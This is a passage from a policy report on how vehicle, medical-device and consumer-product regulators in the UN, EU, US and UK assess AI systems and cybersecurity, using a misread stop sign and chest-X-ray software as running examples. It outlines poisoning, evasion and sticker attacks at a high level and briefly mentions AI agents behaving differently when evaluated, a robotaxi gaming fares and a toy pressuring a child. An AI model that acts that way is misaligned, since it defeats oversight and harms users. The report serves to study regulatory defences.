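Engineers have a separate international standard for each of these problems. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the avoidance of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, whether caused by a worn-out chip or a programming mistake. For each hazard, engineers consider how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could avoid that harm. The worse the combination, the stricter the requirements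 for development and testing.

A car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers this problem. For example, low sun may blind a working camera, or the designers may not have accounted for trams. Engineers look for triggering conditions that lead to dangerous behaviour, then improve the system or restrict where and when it can drive.

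ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering. Engineers list what an attacker might target, work out the possible routes to it, and rate each route by how much damage an attack could do and how difficult it would be. They use these ratings to choose protections, and keep looking for new weaknesses after the car goes on sale.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends the standards on functional safety and safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) to AI. Under it, developers specify what the training data need to contain, check the data for gaps, and build an argument that the AI is safe enough for its job.

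All these standards are voluntary. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the main international law on vehicle cybersecurity, mentions ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as examples of what an approval authority's staff should know. But carmakers have to convince the authority that they comply, and they widely use ISO/SAE 21434 to do so, according to *UN R155 compliance* by the security company VicOne.

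### A certificate for the company and approval for the car

Regulation 155 comes from a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) forum in Geneva where governments agree on common vehicle rules. It requires the authority to assess a manufacturer before approving any of its cars.

The manufacturer has to show that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes and responsibilities through which it finds and deals with the risk of attacks. The system has to cover development, production and the period after production ends, until no vehicle of that type is still running. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It can withdraw the certificate at any time if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements.

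The authority then assesses the vehicle type. It checks documents, including the manufacturer's risk assessment and test results, and tests a vehicle to see whether it has the documented protections. It tests a sample of these protections, concentrating on the highest risks. The authority often delegates this work to a technical service, a testing organisation it has designated. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer's risk assessment was not exhaustive, its protections or tests were inadequate, or it provided too little information.

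Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. A company that supplies the camera software therefore has no certificate of its own under the regulation. The carmaker must identify the risks the supplier brings and usually deals with them by contract.

After approval, the manufacturer reports to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. In the EU, Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Great Britain began applying it to new types in June 2026.

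Regulation 156 uses the same two levels for software updates. The manufacturer needs an update management system for the organisation and must meet specific requirements for each vehicle type, according to *Software updates* by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Before sending out an update, the manufacturer must work out whether the new software affects safety or anything the authority approved. An identification number for the approved software helps inspectors check which version a car has. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to its previous state, according to *Software Update Management System (SUMS)* by the certification company UL.

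These rules make it harder for a carmaker to change an approved car without telling anyone. They help less in judging how much a retrained model has changed. A new version might, for example, read signs better on average but do worse at one unusual type of junction.

### The safety case for automated driving

No list of tests could cover everything a driverless car might meet on the road. The new UN regulation on automated driving, Regulation 185, therefore depends mainly on a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the Geneva forum that the regulation relied on these more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

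A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car stops safely at junctions in a particular city. It would argue that the car can recognise every kind of stop sign there and has a backup if it misses one. The evidence could include simulations, trials on a closed track and driving on public roads. The manufacturer also has to show that its test methods are credible. A simulator that only shows clean signs, for instance, would provide little evidence that the car can recognise dirty ones.

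An automated driving system must pose no unreasonable risk and be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Auditors check whether the manufacturer can keep the car that safe, for instance whether engineers investigate near misses and managers listen to those engineers. Cars must also record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must report serious occurrences.

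The forum voted for two versions of the rules on 24 June 2026. One, Regulation 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, more than half of the agreement's 62 parties took part and agreed unanimously. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

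Regulation 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July, and the 1958 agreement gives them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which require a safety management system and documentation showing that the car is free of unreasonable risk.

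### The misread road sign

Suppose a manufacturer asks Germany's approval authority, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), to approve a driverless car once Regulation 185 is in force. In testing, the car mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign and drove through the junction without stopping. The analysis of this failure depends on its cause.

| Cause | Analysis | Evidence for the KBA | Main UN regulation |
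|---|---|---|---|
| A failing chip corrupts the camera image | Functional safety | Fault analysis; tests with deliberately introduced faults | 185 |
| Dirt covers part of the sign | SOTIF | Tests with dirty, faded and half-hidden signs | 185 |
| Somebody put a specially designed sticker on the sign | Cybersecurity engineering | Threat analysis; tests with such stickers | 155 |
| The model learned to look for a white line on the road | SOTIF, with ISO/PAS 8800 | Analysis of the training images; tests at many kinds of junction | 185 |
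| An attacker planted misleading training images | Cybersecurity engineering, then SOTIF | Checks on data suppliers; tests of the trained model | 155 and 185 |

A faulty chip or a dirty sign is fairly easy to deal with because engineers know how chips fail and know that signs get dirty. The car could compare images from two cameras, or slow down when its reading of a sign is uncertain.

It is less clear whether Regulation 155 covers the sticker. Its long annex of threats that manufacturers must consider includes spoofed messages, stolen keys and tampered updates, but not altered road signs. The closest example is a magnet used to tamper with a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which should include the sticker, since researchers have known about such attacks for years. However, the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to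 electrical or electronic components, and a manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a metal sign is not such a threat. The KBA would do better to ask for the tests than to settle this argument, because the safety case must show that the car reads signs reliably either way.

One way the regulation suggests protecting sensor data is to compare information from different sources. If the car's map shows a stop sign at the junction, the car can stop even if its camera misses or misreads the sign. This would help with all five causes, as long as the map is up to date.

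If an attacker planted the training images, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, may also get involved, because it supervises the security of large carmakers' own networks under the NIS2 rules. The BSI would deal with any break-in at the carmaker, while the KBA, which approves vehicles, would deal with the car. If the images came from a public website that the attacker had altered, there might be no break-in for the BSI to investigate.

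### Learned errors that nobody anticipated

SOTIF covers the error about the white line even though nobody anticipated it. Under ISO 21448, developers are expected to search for unknown dangerous situations as well as known ones, for instance by driving in varied places and simulating unusual scenes. The missing line is a triggering condition, as low sun is. An engineer can discover that the car fails at junctions that have no white line before anyone understands what the model has learned.

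The search can still miss a failure. Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the car misreads fewer than one stop sign in a million. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of reading *n* signs correctly in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ. With *p* at one in a million, that chance falls to 5 per cent after about three million signs. The car therefore needs to read about three million signs without a mistake before the manufacturer can make the claim with 95 per cent confidence.

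Even then, the result applies only to places like those in the test. If every test route ran through cities that paint a line at each stop sign, the car could pass all three million and still fail at a village junction without one. ISO/PAS 8800 could help because it directs attention to the training data. An engineer might notice that nearly all the images had lines, but only after thinking to sort them by type of junction.

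Some learned errors would remain outside SOTIF even with more testing. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, deals with physical harm, so it would not cover a robotaxi that learned to take slow routes because they increase the fare. It also leaves attacks to the cybersecurity standard. Finally, it assumes that a system behaves in tests much as it does on the road. That assumption is probably safe for a model that reads signs, but the cybersecurity agencies' 2026 guidance on AI agents warns that an agent may behave differently when it appears to be under evaluation.

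The analysis is harder for newer designs, in which some companies use a single AI model for the entire task, from camera image to steering. Such a model may never identify a sign as a separate step, so testers can only observe whether the car stops. In October 2026, Japan said it was difficult to find the root cause of an accident in such cars and proposed that governments discuss whether the cars need specific requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

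The Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would work alongside those for safety, cybersecurity and updates. It would cover data, training, testing and changes to models, so authorities would not have to reapprove a model with each new version. This would be convenient for companies that retrain often, but it would make authorities even more dependent on a company's judgement about which changes matter.

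### Who supplies the security expertise

Vehicle authorities traditionally employed people who understood brakes and crash tests. Regulation 155 also requires them and their technical services to have staff with cybersecurity skills, but it does not require them to involve a cybersecurity agency.

In Germany, the BSI advises the KBA on cybersecurity in approvals and market surveillance, but the KBA makes the decision and can order a recall. The KBA can therefore draw on people who study attacks on many kinds of system, while the manufacturer still deals with one authority that can weigh security against safety. For example, a security specialist might want the car to reject any update with a suspicious signature, while a safety engineer might worry that this would leave a known braking fault unrepaired.

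Technical services, such as Germany's TÜV companies, do much of the detailed work. Manufacturers pay them and can usually choose among them, which gives each service some reason not to be the strictest. The authority is supposed to correct for this, so it needs enough expertise of its own to recognise a weak report.

### The American approach

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against the standards of the safety regulator, NHTSA, and need no government approval before selling them. Most of those standards assume a human driver, and no federal standard requires a driverless car to show that it can recognise a stop sign. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of how 81 of the agency's standards apply to innovative designs, including automated vehicles.

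NHTSA's main power is over defects. If a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer has to recall it, whether the cause is a cracked part, a security vulnerability or a model that learned the wrong behavior. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet.

A more recent recall concerned how driverless cars respond to stopped school buses. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after one of its cars drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year, five of them in November after Waymo had updated its software. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. The recall consisted of another software update,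 and Waymo reported no injuries.

The district reported more illegal passes after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, began its own inquiry in January 2026. NHTSA could act without proving why the software made the mistake, which is an advantage with learned errors. But the cars had already made the mistake repeatedly around children, and outsiders could not easily tell whether an update had fixed it. A European authority could have asked about school buses before approving the cars, though it might not have thought to do so.

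NHTSA's guidance on cybersecurity and automated driving is voluntary. The agency is updating its automated driving guidance, possibly adding chapters on safety cases and safety management systems, and is accepting comments until July 2027. The US vote for the UN rules does not make them American law. NHTSA represents the United States in the UN forum, and its *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin the process of incorporating all or part of the rules. A country that decides it cannot do so explains why in writing.

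The most forceful American rule on vehicle cybersecurity comes from the Commerce Department. In January 2025, its Bureau of Industry and Security banned certain connected-vehicle technology from suppliers with ties to China or Russia because it was worried about spying and remote sabotage. The ban applies to software for connectivity and automated driving from model year 2027, and to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. The department considers who controls the supplier and does not test the product, so how secure a system is does not affect whether it is banned.

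### Whether joint approval works

Little published evidence shows whether Regulation 155 has made cars harder to hack. Failed attacks often leave no public record, and manufacturers send their yearly reports to the authorities.

Regulation 155 has affected what companies sell. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because adapting its older electronics would have been too expensive. But in December 2024 Der Spiegel reported that Volkswagen's software subsidiary had left data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including the locations of many of them. The regulation lists this kind of leak among the threats that manufacturers must consider. The leak shows that a company can go through the approval process and still expose data on a large scale, though one case doesn't prove that approval fails.

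Authorities seem to doubt one another's audits. Countries under the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals, but several delegations in Geneva opposed automatic recognition of management system certificates, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Judging a company's security processes requires more discretion than measuring a car's brakes, which can be done in much the same way anywhere. Authorities have to share their assessment methods before granting their first approval, to reduce differences in how they assess companies and vehicles. Italy's transport ministry, for instance, published separate procedures for the company certificate and the vehicle type in 2022.

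Under Regulation 155, manufacturers are also expected to keep monitoring a vehicle type after production ends, but a paper submitted to the UN working group raised the unresolved questions of what legal basis such duties have and which authority they concern. A car may stay on the road for 15 years after its model goes out of production, so this uncertainty could affect most of its working life.

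Regulation 185 has similar gaps before its first approval. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that it lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements. An authority might therefore know what the car must do but not how to check that it does, and two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car.

Monitoring after sale may be the most useful part of the system for errors nobody anticipated. A European Commission paper from October 2026 reports a test of whether simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 and the estimated time to collision scored 0.832. Such measurements could reveal a dangerous driving pattern before anyone is hurt. They would be less useful for the misread stop sign, because at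 an empty junction there is no vehicle in front and nothing to collide with.

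## The FDA's oversight of AI-enabled medical devices and their cybersecurity

Makers of many medical devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Since 2023, federal law has also required companies to cover cybersecurity in their applications, so the FDA itself reviews security as well as safety.

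### Section 524B

Companies usually get permission to sell a device in one of three ways. Most file a 510(k), which shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective.

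Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds cybersecurity requirements to all three routes for any "cyber device". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines this as a device that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so a USB port or a Bluetooth chip can be enough, even if the maker never meant the device to go online.

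The maker of a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including how it will work with outsiders who report them. It must also have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It must supply patches on a "reasonably justified regular cycle" for known vulnerabilities that pose an unacceptable risk, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. The law sets no deadline in days, unlike the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires warnings within 24 hours.

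The company must also give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components in the device. When the Log4j flaw became public in 2021, many hospitals had to ask each manufacturer whether its products contained the faulty code. A manufacturer with an accurate list can answer that in minutes. The law doesn't require companies to share the list with anyone else, but the FDA recommends that they give it to customers too.

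All these duties depend on a submission to the FDA. A company that sold a monitor in 2015 and never files for a new version has no section 524B duties for it. However, Congress specified that the section does not limit the FDA's other powers over older devices.

Congress gave CISA only a supporting role, with no authority over whether a device goes on sale. The FDA must consult CISA's director when reviewing its cybersecurity guidance and publish information on how hospitals and manufacturers can get CISA's help.

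### Refusing a submission

Won and Shapiro (2023) reported in *It's the Law Now* that the FDA would add section 524B to its "refuse to accept" checklist on 1 October 2023. The FDA uses this checklist to turn away incomplete submissions before reviewing them in depth. It can also reject a complete submission if the evidence of security is poor. Failure to comply with section 524B is also a prohibited act under the statute, so a company that stops patching its device after approval can face enforcement.

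Companies read the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) to find out what the agency wants to see. This final guidance, issued in February 2026, replaced a June 2025 version with small changes. DLA Piper (2026) described it as an update to match the FDA's new quality management rules, which took effect the day before the guidance was issued. In *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance*, the certification company NSF found no new testing requirements.

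The guidance recommends that companies build security into development, model the threats to a device, document its security architecture and test its defences. For example, the threat model for software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs should consider what happens if an intruder on the hospital network alters an image on its way from the scanner. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky et al., 2019) showed that this kind of attack can work. The researchers used AI to add tumours to some CT scans and remove them from others, and three radiologists who did not know about the tampering misdiagnosed nearly all the altered scans.

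The recommendations are not binding, and companies may meet the statute in other ways. Companies that sell to the government have another reason to take security seriously. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) warned device makers about the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that defraud the government. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers, agreed to pay $9.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security weaknesses.

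### What the FDA asks about the AI

The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices had 1,247 entries in July 2025 and has grown since. About three quarters were for radiology, such as X-ray software.

The FDA published its main guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), as a draft in January 2025, and it was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had planned to publish the final version in fiscal 2026 if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finishing it was a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Until the guidance is final, companies can use the draft to guess what reviewers will ask, but the FDA has marked every page "Not for Implementation".

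In the draft, the FDA asks companies to explain where their training data came from and to test the model on separate data. It also asks for results for subgroups, such as patients of different ages or images from different scanners, because good average performance can hide poor performance in one group. It warns that a model can learn features that are "spurious to the identification or treatment of the disease".

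Collapsed lungs are a real example. Doctors often treat them by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that a model did much worse on patients without a drain, who are still waiting for treatment. The model resembles the car that looked for a white line instead of a stop sign. Subgroup tests can reveal the problem, but only if someone thinks to separate the images with drains from those without.

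Data drift can also make a model perform worse after sale, for instance if a hospital buys a new scanner. The FDA acknowledges in the draft that testing before sale may not fully control this risk, and that staff may be slow to notice a decline if the process is highly automated. The agency recommends a plan for how the company will monitor performance, detect changes in the input data and fix problems. Whether the company needs a plan depends on the device's route to market.

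| Route | What the company shows | Monitoring plan for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Generally not required, unless the rules for that device type demand one |
| De Novo | A new type of device is safe enough with suitable controls | FDA may require one for the whole device type |
| Premarket approval | Device is safe and effective | FDA may make one a condition of approval |

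The great majority of AI-enabled devices have come through the 510(k) route, so most don't require a plan to detect declining performance. Companies must still report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. But if software misses a collapsed lung, the miss may look like an ordinary human error, and then nobody would report the software.

### Permission to change a model in advance

Normally, a significant change to a device needs a new submission, a requirement that poorly suits software that improves with retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain future changes along with the original device. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. It issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for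 a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a company with such a plan doesn't have to file a new application for each change it covers. The X-ray company might plan to retrain its model every year with images from new brands of scanner. It would describe the change, set out how it will collect and test the images, and assess what could go wrong. One condition might be that the new version must detect at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one, including in patients without a drain. If the retrained model fails, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to detect lung cancer as well, it needs a new submission because that would change what the device is for.

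The plan solves a problem that European vehicle authorities are still discussing. It also makes test quality more important, because the FDA will not review each new version before it reaches patients.

If a company retrains its model on new images from hundreds of hospitals, someone who breaks into one hospital's systems could poison the training data. A good change control plan should therefore include security checks on the data as well as tests of the model.

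### Where the AI and security reviews meet

The FDA's draft guidance on AI includes a cybersecurity section, written partly to help companies comply with section 524B. The section covers data poisoning, evasion (inputs crafted to deceive a model), the theft or reconstruction of models, and ways an attacker could expose training data or make a model biased.

The FDA suggests countering poisoning by checking where data came from and using cryptographic hashes to detect changes. It suggests countering evasion with strict checks on inputs and adversarial training, in which developers train the model on deceptive examples so that it learns to resist them. Adversarial training can make the model less accurate on ordinary patients, so the FDA asks companies to explain how they handled the trade-off. A regulator responsible only for security might push for the most resistant model even if it misses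 more collapsed lungs, but the FDA has to consider both security and accuracy.

The two reviews overlap most on drift. In its monitoring section, the FDA attributes drift to causes such as changing patients and diseases. In its cybersecurity section, it warns that attackers could cause drift by gradually shifting the input data, and it recommends continuous performance monitoring as a defence against some attacks. If the X-ray software starts to miss collapsed lungs, the same monitoring could reveal the decline whether a new scanner or an intruder caused it, but the company would then need security logs to identify the cause.

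The draft is weaker on how to test for attacks on the model. Its minimum is fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Both are standard for ordinary software. But a deceptive X-ray can be a valid image file that arrives through the normal channel, so a device could pass both tests and still be easy to fool.

### The Contec patient monitor

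The Contec CMS8000 is an ordinary connected device that displays a patient's vital signs. It came on the market around 2005, according to Englert, who works on medical device security. Its problems show how the FDA and CISA divide the work when a device turns out to be insecure.

The Hacker News' *CISA and FDA Warn of Critical Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 Patient Monitors* (2025) reported that an anonymous outside researcher had told CISA about flaws in the CMS8000. CISA analysed the monitor's firmware, or built-in software, and found that it bypassed the network settings to contact a fixed internet address, which could let somebody upload files to the monitor and take control of it. The monitor also sent patient data to an outside address. Another flaw let attackers run their own code on the device, and CISA warned that they could attack every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once.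 CISA gave the flaws a severity score of up to 9.3 out of 10.

CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* also explained that patients might get the wrong treatment if a monitor malfunctioned. SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings* reported that some outside researchers disputed the word "backdoor" because they thought the monitor had an insecure design rather than a deliberate hidden entrance. The distinction matters for judging Contec, a Chinese company, but a hospital had to disconnect the monitor either way.

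CISA and the FDA both published warnings on 30 January 2025. In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the FDA told hospitals to unplug the network cable, turn off any wireless connection and use the monitor only at the bedside. It told them to stop using the monitor if they could not turn off the wireless connection or relied on watching patients from another room. The FDA knew of no injuries or attacks. It said it had authorised the monitor only for wired connections, although some units on sale had wireless ones.

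The agencies cooperate under an October 2018 memorandum of agreement between the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The department works with researchers and companies to coordinate how vulnerabilities are handled, and the FDA contributes its knowledge of devices and assesses the risk to patients. In the Contec case, CISA could explain what the software did, and the FDA could advise nurses on whether to keep using the monitor.

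Only the FDA could have forced Contec to act. CISA could at most have directed federal bodies, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, to disconnect their monitors. The FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, and it can stop illegal devices at the border. But a mandatory recall would have been harder to justify because there were no known injuries. In its notice, the FDA announced no recall order and said that it and CISA would keep working with Contec.

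Contec's patch, available by 2 July 2025, five months after the warning, removed the monitor's networking altogether. That deals with the attacks, but hospitals that bought the monitors so that one nurse could watch several patients from a desk can no longer use them that way. Section 524B might have prevented some of this if it had existed when Contec first applied, since the FDA could have asked for a security assessment and a patching plan. Because the device predated that section, the FDA had to rely on its general powers and on persuasion.

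### The same device in Europe

In the EU, a notified body assesses most medical software before sale. The Digital Omnibus kept medical devices within the AI Act's high-risk rules when it moved machinery out, so Article 15 of the Act will apply to the X-ray software from August 2028. The law will then require the company to deal with poisoning and evasion where appropriate, whereas the FDA discusses those attacks in non-binding guidance. Until then, the device must meet the security requirements in the EU's medical device law.

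The EU's current arrangement may not last, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would also take AI-enabled devices out of the AI Act's direct scope. The American approach has a practical advantage in that one agency, the FDA, reviews the clinical, AI and security evidence and can later order a recall, whereas a company in Europe deals first with a notified body and then with a national authority.

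### How well the system works

Research suggests that many FDA-authorised AI devices reach hospitals with little clinical evidence. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 of these devices and looked for studies that had tested them on patient data. It found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43 per cent. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. Some companies may have shown the FDA unpublished results, but hospitals can't use those to choose a product.

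*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 950 authorised devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6 per cent, had 182 recalls between them, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls, which suggests that better testing before sale would catch some faults. The study can't prove this, because companies that skip clinical tests may differ in other ways. Recall records might also miss faults in devices that nobody has checked.

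There is much less evidence on whether section 524B has made devices harder to attack. Hospitals keep equipment for many years, so most of it probably predates the law, and any benefit will appear slowly.

The FDA is considering whether to rely more on monitoring devices that use generative AI after they are sold. It published a discussion paper in August 2026, but *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. Because nobody can test every answer such a device might give, the FDA suggests assessing a device's competence somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. The FDA would judge risk by how independently the device acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Devices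 that plan and carry out several steps by themselves would face extra tests.

According to the law firm Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of the device's output. The exchange would be reasonable if monitoring were mandatory and effective, but the FDA doesn't generally require a monitoring plan for most AI devices today. Monitoring would also be harder for a device built on another company's general-purpose model, because the device maker may know little about that model or how it changes.

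## Consumer products that contain AI

American toymakers, unlike the makers of many medical devices, do not need a regulator's permission to start selling a product. An accredited laboratory must test children's toys for hazards such as lead and small parts, but no federal rule requires anyone to check what an AI toy might say to a child.

### How far the CPSC's powers go

The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a consumer product as an "article, or component part thereof" that companies make or distribute for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's report *The Consumer Product Safety Act* describes this definition as broad, with exceptions for a number of products that other federal agencies regulate, such as cars and medical devices.

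The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can act against a "substantial product hazard", which the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards* defines as a breach of a safety rule, or a defect, that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. The Code defines a risk of injury as a risk of "death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness".

Faulty software can meet that test. In 2014 Nest recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence an alarm by waving could also delay a real one. Nest fixed the alarms by switching the feature off over the internet.

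A cyberattack can create a safety hazard that falls under the authority of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Before a 2018 hearing on connected products, the CPSC described how a safe product could become hazardous through malicious, incorrect or careless changes to its code. It excluded privacy and the security of personal data from the hearing. The CPSC's role therefore covers a hacked heater that starts a fire, but not a hacked baby monitor that only lets a stranger listen.

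The agency takes a similar position on AI. In a February 2026 speech to toymakers, Peter Feldman said that the CPSC was "not a content regulator" and had no authority to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm (*Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*). He said its authority also excluded physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation".

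The scope of that second exclusion is unclear. If a toy tells a child how to light a match and the child gets burned, a lawyer could argue that the toy's operation caused the burn, because talking is how the toy operates. Feldman would presumably reply that the match caused it.

Feldman said the CPSC had found no evidence that AI in toys had injured any children. This is limited reassurance, because the agency's main injury data come from hospital emergency departments, where doctors would record a burn but might never hear about the toy that caused it.

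Three Democratic senators had asked the CPSC in January to protect children from AI products, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*. Mondaq's *Playtime With AI* noted that the agency had issued no formal guidance on AI toys at that point. CPSC staff published a report in 2021 on assessing products that use AI, but the agency's recent work mostly concerns its own use of the technology. Its AI strategy aims to find hazards faster, and Feldman described AI tools that identify risky imports.

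The law provides for five CPSC commissioners, but President Trump removed the three Democrats in May 2025 and another member left that August, which left Feldman as the only commissioner. The Toy Association's *CPSC passes two new final rules for toys and issues policy updates* reported that he issued a statement on keeping safety operations running. The White House has also proposed moving the agency's work into the health department, which would need Congress's approval. The CPSC had a little over 500 employees in 2024 to cover thousands of types of products.

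Even so, Feldman reported a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025. His view of psychological harm is an interpretation of the statute, so a later chairman could change it without a new law, although a court might disagree.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles privacy and misleading claims. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), companies need a parent's consent to collect personal information online from children under 13 and must keep that information reasonably secure. In 2018 the toymaker VTech, which sells electronic toys, paid $650,000 to settle FTC charges after a hacker obtained data about millions of children.

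The FTC can also act against unfair business practices, but under a 1980 policy, emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. If a toy distresses a child by begging her not to leave, the harm could therefore fall outside both agencies' authority.

### The EU's general and toy safety rules

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products and risks that more specific EU laws don't address. Article 6 lists what companies and authorities should consider when judging whether a product is safe, and two of the items concern software.

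One item is the cybersecurity a product needs against outside influences that could affect its safety, including malicious third parties. The loss of a connection also counts, so the maker of a smoke alarm has to consider what happens if the alarm's server goes down. The other item is the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities".

The second clause is much less demanding than the rules for learning machines, since it doesn't limit what a product may learn or require a log of its decisions. But it is harder to avoid, because a maker gains little by arguing about whether its product "evolves". A toy that remembers conversations and changes its behavior because of them should be covered even if the underlying model never changes.

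The regulation's recitals cite the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental well-being, and mention the mental health risks of connected products, especially for children. An authority that wanted to act against a toy over its conversations could cite these recitals to argue that "safety" includes mental health.

The new Toy Safety Regulation, (EU) 2025/2509, explicitly requires toymakers to consider risks to children's mental health, where relevant, when they assess a toy. It applies only from 1 August 2030. Until then, authorities can use the 2009 toy directive, with the General Product Safety Regulation filling its gaps.

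The AI Act may add little for most toys, because toymakers that follow harmonised standards can usually assess their own products, which keeps the toys out of the high-risk category. The Act's ban on exploiting children's vulnerability still applies. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a banned toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. A toy that only answers a question about knives would probably not fall under the ban.

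### A safety regulator that polices security

In the UK, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces security rules as well as safety rules. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 (PSTI Act) and its regulations have applied to connected consumer products, including toys, since April 2024. They ban universal default passwords and require makers to explain how to report a security flaw and how long they will supply security updates.

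The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. It can stop sales and impose fines of up to £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It already deals with makers, importers and shops, and knows how to run a recall. The National Cyber Security Centre may be less suited to enforcement because it relies on companies to report their security weaknesses voluntarily, and they might report less if it could also fine them.

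The rules are also simple enough for a product inspector to check. If ten cameras all come with the password "admin", an inspector can spot the violation without a specialist in network attacks. However, a toy could meet all three requirements and still send children's conversations to a badly protected server.

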